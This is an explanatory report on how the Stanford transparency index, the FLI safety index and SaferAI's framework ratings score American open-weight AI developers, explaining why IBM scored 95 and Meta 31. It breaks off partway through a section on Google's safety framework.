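# How transparency and safety scorecards rate American developers of open-weight AI models

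## What do the scorecards measure, and which American companies release open weights?

An AI scorecard is a set of ratings of several AI companies against the same criteria, published by an outside body, usually a university group or a non-profit. Unlike benchmarks, which rate models, scorecards rate companies on what they disclose and how they handle risk.

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Stanford index), which scores each company out of 100 for the information it discloses about its main model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index (the FLI index), in which a panel of experts grades companies from A to F for their safety practices in six domains. SaferAI, a French non-profit, gives percentage scores to safety frameworks, which are companies'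 policies for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from their most capable models.

Some of the companies on these lists let anyone download their models, and others only rent them out.

### Open-weight, closed and fully open models

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it by training it further.

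An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the company also publishes the training data and code. Meta's Muse Spark Open is a recent American example. It has 816 billion weights and, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), fits on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. Someone who owns those computers can use the model without further contact with Meta.

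A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer controls. Customers send it text over the internet and get text back without receiving the weights.

The developer of a fully open model releases the training data and code along with the weights, so that other people can study how the model was made or train it again. The usual American example is OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Publishing the data makes possible tools like OlmoTrace, which Ai2 (2025) described in a newsletter. OlmoTrace takes a passage the model has written, searches a training collection of several trillion tokens (word fragments), and shows the documents that contain matching text. Nobody outside Meta could build the same tool for Muse Spark Open, because Meta released the weights without the data.

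Lambert's Harvard guest lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026), gave Nvidia's Nemotron models as the prime example of an intermediate case, since Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind them. The terms are also used loosely. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) used "open-weight" in the headline and "open-source" in the text for the same models. In its stricter sense, "open source" requires much more than downloadable weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition.

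Licences also vary. Several American developers use Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits nearly any use, including commercial use. Meta uses its own licence for Muse Spark Open, with "limited commercial terms" that make the model free for many developers but presumably not all.

### Access, information and conduct

People often confuse three separate things: whether a company shares its weights, whether it shares information, and whether it behaves safely.

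*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) by four of the researchers behind the Stanford index, distinguishes openness from transparency. A model is open if its weights are public. A company is transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power training took, or what customers use the model for. Risk disclosure is the part of transparency that covers which risks the company considered, what tests it ran, what safeguards it added, how well those safeguards worked when measured, and what has gone wrong since. Safe conduct is what the company actually does, such as testing a model before release and holding it back if it fails.

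An invented company, Larchfield, trains a large model and puts the weights online under Apache 2.0, so it does about as well as possible on access to weights. It also publishes a two-page blog post with some benchmark scores and one sentence saying the model passed a safety review. The post doesn't describe the data, the computing power or the content of the review, so Larchfield does badly on information. For the review, one engineer spent an afternoon asking the model about dangerous pathogens, got some alarming answers and told a manager, who released the model on schedule anyway. Nobody could learn of this bad conduct from the blog post.

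Suppose Larchfield publishes the engineer's notes and the manager's decision. Its risk disclosure is now fairly good, but its conduct has not improved, because the same model is still on the same website. Suppose instead that Larchfield had spent three months on testing with outside biologists and fixed the problems that turned up, then published the same two-page post. Its conduct would be much better, but it would be no more transparent than before. A scorecard that measures disclosure would give Larchfield a higher score in the first case but not in the second.

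Public weights make up for some missing information. A university laboratory could download Larchfield's model and find the pathogen answers itself, whereas with a closed model it could test only what the owner's interface and terms allowed. But the laboratory could not work out from the weights what Larchfield knew before the release or which documents it used for training. By then, other people would also have copies, which Larchfield has no way to recall. This is a reason to care more about risk disclosure, and especially its timing, for open-weight models than for closed ones.

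Meta's release of Muse Spark Open is a real case for comparison. Meta acknowledged that open weights "carry their own considerations" and said it had given the model extra safety training for that reason. On the day of release, it said the model had met the thresholds in its safety framework, referred readers to a model card (a document summarizing the model) for detailed results, and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Meta disclosed much more than Larchfield did in its two pages, but it still released the weights before the full report.

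### The American developers

Seven American organisations account for most of the open-weight models that matter for the scorecards.

- Meta began with Llama in February 2023 and did more than any other American company to make open weights common. Its newer open models carry the name Muse. Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough for a laptop, came out in August 2026, and Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October.
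- IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and its open models are the Granite family. Recent additions, which the news feed AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* lists, are small models for reading documents, among them Granite Docling V2 in versions of 2 billion and 500 million parameters (another word for weights), under Apache 2.0.
- Nvidia, the chip maker, releases the Nemotron language models along with open models for robotics, biology and driving. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, presented Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt in October. On 1 December Nvidia announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision, which makes quick choices on behalf of AI agents, and gave early 2027 as the date for the first Nemotron 4 model.
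- Google keeps its main Gemini models closed and releases a separate open family, Gemma. Gemma 4 has the Apache 2.0 licence, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* records. Earlier versions came under Google's own licences, and Lambert's newsletter Interconnects noted that these sometimes included minor restrictions on use.
- OpenAI also sells mostly closed models. Its open ones are gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which appeared on 5 August 2025, the date of Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). They were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to the State of AI Report, and they too have the Apache 2.0 licence.
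- Microsoft releases Phi, a line of models that Dugan (2026), in *State of the Union's Open Source AI*, characterised as small but capable.
- Ai2 is the one non-profit here and the only one of the seven whose main language models are fully open. Interconnects called its OLMo 3 32B Think the best fully open reasoning model, though Lambert has worked on OLMo and is not a neutral judge. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded $152 million to an open-model project that Ai2 leads.

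Smaller developers also release open weights, including Hugging Face with its SmolLM models and the startup Arcee with Trinity. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in late 2025, promising to become America's open frontier lab.

Scorecards often rate a company on one flagship model. For Google and OpenAI, the 2025 Stanford index used a closed model from each company, so their scores do not describe their open-weight models, Gemma and gpt-oss.

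Federal policy has favoured open releases since 23 July 2025, when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the plan in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* as directed mainly at government itself. According to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, a section on open models proposed meetings to spread their use among small and medium-sized businesses, and better access to computing power, software and data for academics and startups. Semafor reported that the White House also suggested a financial market for computing power, which might work like the spot and forward markets for commodities.

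Competition with China is a large part of the background. In August 2026, by Mozilla's count, seven of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight models from Chinese developers. American companies also support open weights, at least on paper. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed an industry letter supporting them in July 2026, and that Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend. Anthropic had not signed.

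### Why outsiders keep score, and on what evidence

One reason to score companies is that they decide what to build and release, yet most measurement in AI concerns the capabilities and risks of the technology, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They also think "transparency" is too vague to be much use until it is broken down. A company can claim to be transparent and nobody can prove otherwise. It is harder to be vague about a single indicator, meaning one criterion on a scorecard, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data.

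The scores are meant to inform policymakers, journalists, customers and investors, and to put some pressure on the companies. On several subjects, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to bring more disclosure, and they ask whether governments should step in. California and the European Union have already passed laws that require some transparency about the risks of the most advanced models. Raters do not need a law to score companies, and they can apply the same questions to companies in different countries.

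The scorers have no power to inspect companies, and nearly all of their evidence is material that the companies chose to publish or hand over. For the 2025 Stanford index, seven of the thirteen companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered information on the other six themselves, using AI agents to help with the search and having a person review every item. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines public documents and benchmark results with companies' answers to a survey. The panel's comments also draw on reports of how companies have behaved, which include some evidence that no company volunteered. SaferAI rates companies' published frameworks, which describe what they have promised to do.

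A low score may mean that a company does little, or that it does a lot but doesn't disclose it, and the scorers usually cannot tell which. High scores are also ambiguous, though less so. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, and they acknowledge that the effort a company puts in considerably affects its score. Some of the difference between two companies' scores may therefore reflect whether staff had the time or instructions to fill in the forms.

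Outsiders can't always check the information that companies publish. Companies tend to report many tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that they often explain too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the work. In those cases, an outsider can confirm that the company reported a result, but has no good way to confirm the result itself except by designing a new test and running it on the model's weights, if they are available to download.

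## Why did IBM score 95 and Meta 31 on the Stanford index?

IBM and Meta both publish the weights of the models that the Stanford index scored in December 2025. IBM got 95 points out of 100, the highest score of any company since the index began, and Meta got 31. Much of the gap comes from how the two companies filled in the same questionnaire. IBM earned a point on almost every question, including several that it said did not apply. Meta's entry reads "Not disclosed" on about half of the questions.

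### How a company gets its score

The index consists of 100 indicators, each scored zero or one. The 34 upstream indicators cover the training data, the people who prepared it, and the computing power, energy and money used to build the model. The 30 model indicators cover the model itself and its release, including tests of its capabilities and risks and the safeguards added in training. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it hears about misuse. A company's total is the sum of its points, so a list of changes between versions counts as much as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

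Each indicator comes with a question, notes on what earns the point, and an example of a good answer from an imaginary company. To earn the point for training data size, a developer must state the amount in suitable units to one significant figure. The example answer is 3 trillion tokens of text, a million images and 500,000 hours of audio.

Wan and colleagues wrote the indicators in early 2025, took comments from outside reviewers and an advisory board, and in late April asked 23 companies for reports. The seven that agreed had four weeks to write them, or six if they asked for more time. Each agreed with the team on which model was its flagship as of May 2025. The team also included six other companies that it considered too important to leave out, using only what those companies had published themselves. An AI agent helped with this search. On average, it found extra information on 13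 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on 8. It did best on downstream indicators, where information is spread across many web pages, and worst on upstream ones, which require close reading of long technical reports.

Two team members then separately scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company saw its draft scores and had a week to give a first response, and many of these responses led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, each company clarified or corrected about 19 answers, and its final score was 9.71 points higher than its draft score. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gained 19 points at this stage, which is more than three other companies each scored in the end.

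| Company | Flagship model | Weights | Who wrote the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | IBM | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Google | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | OpenAI | 35 |
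| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | 14 |

The list of models and report writers comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2025), which houses the index. Companies that release open weights scored higher on average than the rest, as did companies that sell mainly to businesses.

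Wan and colleagues put Meta at 28 and Anthropic at 43 in a passage on members of an industry group, but at 31 and 46 elsewhere in the paper. The higher figures are almost certainly right. With them, the thirteen totals average 40.69, the published mean, whereas with the lower ones they average 40.23. The individual marks in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* also add up to 31. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also shows Meta down 29 points from its score of 60 in the previous edition.

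### IBM, Google and Meta, subdomain by subdomain

The table below shows the points each of the three companies won in each subdomain, or group of indicators. Wan and colleagues chart the larger subdomains as percentages. The figures for the four smallest (data processing, methods, other resources and accountability) are derived from the totals, the company reports and the paper's text.

| Subdomain | Available | IBM | Google | Meta |
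|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Data processing | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Data properties | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Compute | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Methods | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Other resources | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Upstream total** | **34** | **34** | **8** | **7** |
| Model information | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Model access | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Capabilities | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Risks | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
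| Model mitigations | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Release | 8 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| **Model total** | **30** | **28** | **13** | **12** |
| Usage data | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Impact | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Model behavior policy | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Downstream mitigations | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Acceptable use policy | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Accountability | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Downstream total** | **36** | **33** | **20** | **12** |

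IBM scored 64 points more than Meta, with 27 of those points from the upstream domain, 21 from the downstream domain and 16 from the model domain. Companies averaged only 9.2 of the 34 available upstream points, and Midjourney and Mistral scored none.

IBM's upstream answers disclose much that its competitors keep private. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists IBM's five largest public datasets, four firms that license data to it, and the models (some from Mistral and Microsoft) that it used to generate synthetic data. About 80% of the text, excluding code, is English, and about 40% of the documents concern finance and business. IBM put the cost of its 8-billion-weight Granite 3 model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. No other company in the index named its licensed data sources or released code for training the model.

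Some of the 34 points took less effort than giving a dollar figure for the cost of the model, though the answers were still informative. IBM won five of the twelve data acquisition points by stating that it had not used customers' data or commissioned new data from human workers, so questions about notice to users and workers' instructions and pay did not apply. It won another by saying that its contract with one data supplier, Webhose, forbids it to disclose payment terms. For outside access to the training data, it named an auditor and its own subsidiary Red Hat.

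The scorers accepted several figures from IBM that describe an earlier model than its flagship. The index lists Granite 3.3, but the computing power IBM reported is for Granite 3.0, as are the risk scores that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM's report.

IBM lost two points in the model domain, and no company earned either of them. One was for disclosing how far the training data overlaps with the tests used to measure capabilities, and the other was for providing the means to repeat the tests of safeguards. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* credits the result to a sales pitch as well as to principle. Heiko Ludwig, who manages the data platforms for Granite, said IBM had been telling customers all along, "Here is how the sausage is made".

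Google, by contrast, answered at length and still lost the points. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company argued that details of its training data would help attackers plant harmful material in it or reconstruct private information, and that exact figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods. The scorers recorded these reasons but gave no points for them. They also gave no points when Google said it acquires data by "most of these industry methods" and introduced its list with "for example", because they couldn't tell whether the list was complete.

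Almost all of Google's ten-point lead over Meta comes from the downstream categories, which cover policies on use and arrangements for accountability. Meta did better on basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture, where Google scored no points. Stanford University (2025) reported that Google released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the company about its earlier promises to publish them.

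### What Meta won and lost

Meta disclosed some things about Llama 4 that other large companies did not. Its report says that Meta trained one version, Maverick, on about 22 trillion tokens and another, Scout, on about 40 trillion. According to the report, the data included public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta AI. Meta also estimated that training emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, and no other American Big Tech company gave any environmental figure.

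Meta lost points on 69 indicators. For 50 of them, its report has only "Not disclosed", and for the other 19, the scorers found Meta's information insufficient. Five of those 19 are in the compute subdomain, where Meta came close. Meta reported that training took 7.38 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. That earned no points on four indicators, because the scoring notes required the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs, the usual measure of computing power used in training), the length of the training run in days or weeks, and the number of chips. IBM earned a point from the same kind of figure by multiplying its 832,102 chip-hours by the operations its chips completed in an hour and reporting the result, 5.66 × 10²³ FLOPs. Meta also gave the power draw of each chip in watts but not the total energy, which comes to about 5,200 megawatt-hours using its own numbers.

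Meta scored low mainly because the scorers had no answer from it to accept on 50 indicators. Units don't explain the low score, because even if the scorers had accepted all 19 of the answers they rejected, Meta would have had 50 points, still 45 behind IBM.

The risk section is the most important for an open-weight model, and Meta scored only one point of five there on risks and none on model mitigations. Meta earned the point by listing the dangers it had considered, which were weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), child safety and cyberattacks. It described how it had tested for cyberattacks and concluded that Llama 4 did not introduce risks that might plausibly lead to catastrophe, but it did not give the numerical results the scorers wanted. It also did not name any outside body that had tested the model before release.

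IBM received full marks for risks, but the scorers ask for measurements of the risks that each company itself lists. IBM measured seven kinds of harm: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. It scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on each, where higher is better. These dangers are more ordinary than the ones on Meta's list. A company that measures mild risks thoroughly can therefore outscore one that examines grave risks but doesn't publish the results. Still, IBM was the only one of the thirteen companies to publish results from its risk tests and supply the means to check them.

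Meta scored 0% on mitigations even though it pointed to Llama Guard, a separate model that screens Llama's inputs and outputs. The scorers ruled that Llama Guard was a safeguard added after release, while the indicators in this group cover safeguards built in during the later stages of training. The distinction matters particularly for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads Llama 4 can run it without Llama Guard. On built-in safeguards, Meta said only that it used "a range of techniques", which the scorers found too vague. Llama Guard did earn Meta two points in the downstream domain, one of them on an indicator where Meta's own entry was "Not disclosed".

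The scorers were lenient with Meta elsewhere too. They gave it the point for data acquisition methods for a statement that listed public data, licensed data and data from Meta's products. But the Llama 4 model card, which the same report quotes under a later indicator, also lists human-written data from vendors and synthetic data. Google lost the same point because its list might have been incomplete. Such slips are visible because the index had two scorers and published a reason for every mark, and changing a point or two would not alter the order of IBM, Google and Meta.

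### Rules that move the scores

Under the notes, a company can often earn a point by admitting that it lacks something, such as a whistleblower policy, outside testing of its model before release, or enforcement of its rules on use. More than a dozen of Meta's 50 blank entries were on indicators with an option like this. The option makes sense for a measure of transparency, because it is important for readers to know when nobody outside the company tested a model. But a company with no safeguards, outside testing or oversight could also earn a fair number of points by saying so.

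A related rule covers information that someone else holds. A company that rents its computers may not know how much electricity or water they used, so it gets the point if it says it lacks the figure and names the supplier that has it. Meta trained Llama 4 on its own machines, so it could not use this option for energy, but it might have used a similar one for information about who uses its models. A developer may not know which businesses use a model that people have downloaded, and under the notes, it gets a point for saying so. IBM and Writer both reported to the index that they lacked key information from the businesses that run their models. Meta's entries for outside products and business customers are blank.

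The "top five" rule limits many questions to the five largest items, such as the five biggest sources of licensed data or the five main ways people get the model. Wan and colleagues introduced it after companies asked for full lists had disclosed nothing, and they were lenient about how a company ranked its items. The rule makes points easier to earn but the disclosures less complete. It probably did little for IBM, which had already listed many of its datasets in a technical paper. Meta named no public datasets, so the length of the list would have made no difference.

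Releasing weights earns one point directly, and it helped Meta earn a few more. Meta got the point for free researcher credits by explaining that nobody needs credits for a model they can download. It also got the point for showing users the text a model produces before its final answer, because anyone running Llama sees all of its output. But when asked how fast the model runs on given hardware, Meta said any developer could measure it, and the scorers gave no point because they wanted the company to supply the figure.

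The index gives points only for disclosure, even when the content disclosed is unwelcome. Meta's Llama 4 licence earned the point for describing who may use the model, although it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

### From first place to 31

For the first edition, published in October 2023, the team scored ten companies from public information. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported plenty of room for improvement, with the best scores between 47 and 54 and the lowest at 12. Meta was first with 54, and the average was 37.

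For the second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts they had never made public. Fourteen of the 19 companies they contacted did so. The average score jumped to 58 and the top score to 85. Meta rose only to 60, already close to the average, while IBM scored 64.

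In 2025, Meta fell to 31 while IBM rose to 95. Meta lost points in every domain: 8 upstream, 13 in the model domain and 8 downstream. The most obvious cause is that it published no technical report for Llama 4. The Llama 2 report, which Meta relied on in 2024, listed the kinds of content the model should not produce, and Meta published nothing similar for Llama 4. Meta also stopped disclosing the stages of training, the purpose of each stage, and the instructions it gave to people who created data. It named the type of chip it used but no longer gave the number, which in 2024 it had reported as 16,000 Nvidia A100s.

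The size of the fall is harder to interpret because the questionnaire changed. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 9 were unchanged, and 36 were reworked, split or merged from older ones. The team also made some indicators stricter. A company could previously earn a point for capabilities by saying that its model generates text, but now it has to list the capabilities it worked on in the later stages of training. The mix of companies also changed, and fewer of them wrote their own reports.

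For these reasons, the drop in the average score from 58 to 41 is a weak measure of how much less companies disclose. Comparing only the nine companies scored in both years is slightly more informative. Seven of them fell, but Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost only 2 to 6 points each, and OpenAI lost 14. IBM and Writer gained. If the new questions alone explained Meta's 29-point drop, similar companies would probably have lost more than they did. Meta also stopped disclosing specific facts that it used to disclose. Together, these suggest that a large part of its drop reflects reduced disclosure, though nobody can say how many of the 29 points.

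Only Mistral's score fell further than Meta's, from 55 to 18. Mistral had switched from an open-weight flagship model to a closed one, and it did not write its own report this time.

### EleutherAI's objections

Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) attacked the first edition at length within a month of its release. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* argued that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product, not transparency as researchers understand it. The piece also appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models.

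The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, an open model from an international research collaboration. It lost points for not disclosing information such as the share of its applications in each market sector, which the researchers could not know without spying on people who had downloaded the model. The critics counted more than ten questions that made no sense for a research model with a permissive licence. They also found that the scorers had sometimes missed information in a linked paper. They calculated that BLOOM-Z deserved a score of 85. They acknowledged that they had worked on the model or belonged to institutions that had, so their score is hardly neutral, but the missed information is a matter of fact.

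EleutherAI also objected that access to the weights and training data, which lets outsiders check a company's claims, was worth 3 of the index's 100 points. The index team had replied privately that releasing weights helped a company on six indicators. EleutherAI answered that GPT-4, a closed model about which OpenAI had disclosed very little, had received credit on five of those six.

The critics also complained that companies could play the index as a "pay-to-win game" by hiring people to write a paragraph for every indicator without changing anything else. They denied that writing about a model's possible harms is transparency at all, comparing it to a gun seller handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The comparison is fair for general warnings, which don't describe the seller's own guns, but less so for the results of tests on a particular model, which are closer to a manufacturer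 publishing how often its guns misfire.

Later editions addressed some of these criticisms. Asking companies for reports made scorers less likely to overlook a document. The 2025 edition has stricter notes, so companies gain less from paragraphs with no substance, and a company can now call a test repeatable only if it has released the code and prompts. EleutherAI had complained that questions about energy were unfair to developers who rent computers, which the rule about suppliers addresses. It had also wanted to know how much scores changed when companies disputed them, and Wan and colleagues now report that figure. The 2025 team thanks Lambert, among others, for reviewing its indicators.

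Other objections still stand. Releasing model weights directly earns only one point, all indicators count the same, and developers can earn several points for different aspects of a single test, such as publishing it and letting others repeat it. IBM's report lends some support to the worry about gaming, since almost every answer copies the format of the team's example. But IBM filled that format with costs, quantities and names that outsiders can use.

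None of these objections explains much of the gap between IBM and Meta. Both are companies that wrote their own reports and received the point for open weights, so counting open weights more heavily would raise their scores equally. Giving more credit for openness about data would widen the gap.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) have since published the first edition as *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* in the peer-reviewed journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research.

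### Ties to the companies, and the next edition

The index team declares more of its connections than most scorers of companies would probably think necessary. Four of the eight authors report no ties to any company in the index. The others have the following:

- Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a role at Google in October 2025. The paper says that the scores were final before then and that he had no part in the project afterwards. Rishi Bommasani, another lead author, reviewed his contributions.
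- Percy Liang was a postdoctoral researcher at Google in 2011–12 and a consultant to Microsoft until 2023. He is a co-founder of Together AI, which runs open-weight models for customers.
- Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020.
- Shayne Longpre was an intern at Google in 2022 and 2024.

The two Stanford centres behind the index also have partnerships with Google and IBM, which Wan and colleagues say did not affect the results. The IBM partnership is more likely to raise suspicion because IBM's score was a record. The published reports show no sign that the scorers invented points for IBM, though they did accept its figures for an older model. Google's score of 41 does not look like favouritism. Klyman's move is also a little awkward, because the paper's timeline has the last stage of scoring running from September to December and does not show when the scores became final. Anyone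 who suspects bias can read the answers and the reasons for each mark on the index's website.

The latest edition on the same website is from December 2025. The paper predicts that a 2026 edition will find more disclosure about training data, because European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on. Meta's 31 applies to Llama 4, and the index has no score yet for Muse Spark Open or the rest of the Muse family.

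## What do SaferAI's ratings say about the safety frameworks of Meta, Google and Nvidia?

SaferAI's scorecard is narrower than the Stanford and FLI indexes. It rates only each company's safety framework, based on how much the company commits to in writing. The March 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Meta 21%, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) 20% and Nvidia 16%. The median for the twelve companies was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%.

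Meta and Google scored only a point apart. Meta did better at describing how a disaster might happen, and Google did better at describing safeguards. Nvidia did best on internal organisation and worst on saying how much risk is too much.

### How SaferAI scores a document

Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, and several co-authors had earlier adapted risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. Stelling and colleagues turned that work into 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

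- Risk identification is about how the company finds possible dangers and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk the company will accept and how it would know that a model was near the limit.
- Risk treatment is about safeguards, and whether the company keeps checking that they work.
- Risk governance is about who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

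The second dimension is the most technical. Ideally, a company starts by setting a risk tolerance, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. It then chooses a measure of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and a measure of how well the safeguards work, such as how often people manage to trick the model into helping them. The framework links the two with a rule. For example, if the hacking score passes a certain level, the safeguards must stop more than 99% of attempts to trick the model. If the company can't meet that requirement, it stops development or release until it can.

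SaferAI gives a criterion 0% if the framework doesn't mention it, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for limited information, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 75% for substantial detail. The two highest marks, 90% and 100%, require comprehensive detail. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores.

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a sheet of scores on SaferAI's criteria from July 2025, shows how the weights produce Meta's governance score of 15%. Meta got 75% for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model, 25% for having a management risk committee, and 10% each for naming people responsible for risks and for planning what to do in an incident. These average 30% for decision-making, which is a quarter of the governance score and so adds 7.5 points. Advice and challenge added 4.2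 points, audit 1, culture 0.3, transparency about 1.7 and board oversight none. The total is 14.7, which rounds to 15%.

SaferAI lowers scores for vague wording across its ratings. A company that says "we may consider" an action scores lower than one that says "we will", because outsiders can't later tell whether the vaguer company kept its word. SaferAI wants companies to choose their safeguards before a dangerous model exists, while regulators and the public still have time to object. A company can recover some of these points by letting outside auditors check what it actually does.

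### The scores

The table shows the five rated companies from the report's list of American open-weight developers. The last row combines the best score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
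| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Median of twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best on every criterion | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

Meta's four scores average 21.25, which rounds to 21%, and Nvidia's average 15.5, which rounds to 16%. Google's scores total 81, only 4 fewer than Meta's 85. The ranking of Meta and Google shouldn't carry much weight, because a small disagreement about a few criteria could reverse it.

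Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. One sentence gives Meta 30% for risk analysis, but the tables give 27%. A score of 30% would make Meta's total 22%, so the sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft.

Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field. The bottom row of the table is a fairer comparison because it includes only what at least one company has already put in writing. A company that copied the best of its competitors' frameworks would get 51%, more than twice Meta's score. In risk analysis it would get only 28%, one point more than Meta.

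### Meta: detailed dangers, vague remedies

Meta's Frontier AI Framework lists catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent. For each one, it gives threat scenarios, which describe how someone might use a model to cause the outcome, and examples of the abilities the model would need.

One of the outcomes is an automated break-in at a large company that has installed all its security updates and requires more than a password to log in. In the scenario, the model gets into the network, finds sensitive data, spreads to other machines and steals the data or holds it to ransom. It does this quickly, or for much less than criminals charge for the same service. The warning sign would be a model that reliably solves complex hacking challenges as well as a professional.

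This earned Meta 41% on risk modelling, the highest score of the twelve companies. Meta lost points because it did not estimate how likely or how severe each scenario was, and neither did any other company. Its list of outcomes also earned it 75% on a criterion for stating a risk tolerance in words. But Meta got 22% on risk tolerance as a whole because it did not say what probability of those outcomes it would accept. That was still the highest score.

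Meta was also one of the few companies to describe how it would look for new risks after release. It promised to hold workshops with experts and create new tests for any new scenario the experts identified. SaferAI gave it 50% for this process and 75% for feeding the results back into its assessments. But SaferAI criticised Meta for planning to act only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, because a model could do considerable harm well before that.

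The remedies are much less developed. SaferAI gave Meta 10% for promising to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate", and also 10% for its description of the security measures that would protect its model weights.

Meta did better on stopping development, scoring 50%, which no company exceeded. Its commitment has a loophole, though, because it applies only to a model that "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario. It may not cover a model with the same abilities as an open-weight model that is already public. Google's framework also compares risk with what is already available, and Stelling and colleagues warn that standards of this kind could let safety practices weaken at all the companies together.

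### Google: better safeguards, weaker promises

Google was the only company to cover all four types of risk that SaferAI looks for: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research. It also tied each dangerous capability to one of the security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, and explained why the theft of a model with that capability would be harmful. SaferAI gave it 50% for measurable security thresholds, where ten of the twelve companies scored zero. Google shared the top score for safeguards against misuse, 40%, with Anthropic and OpenAI.

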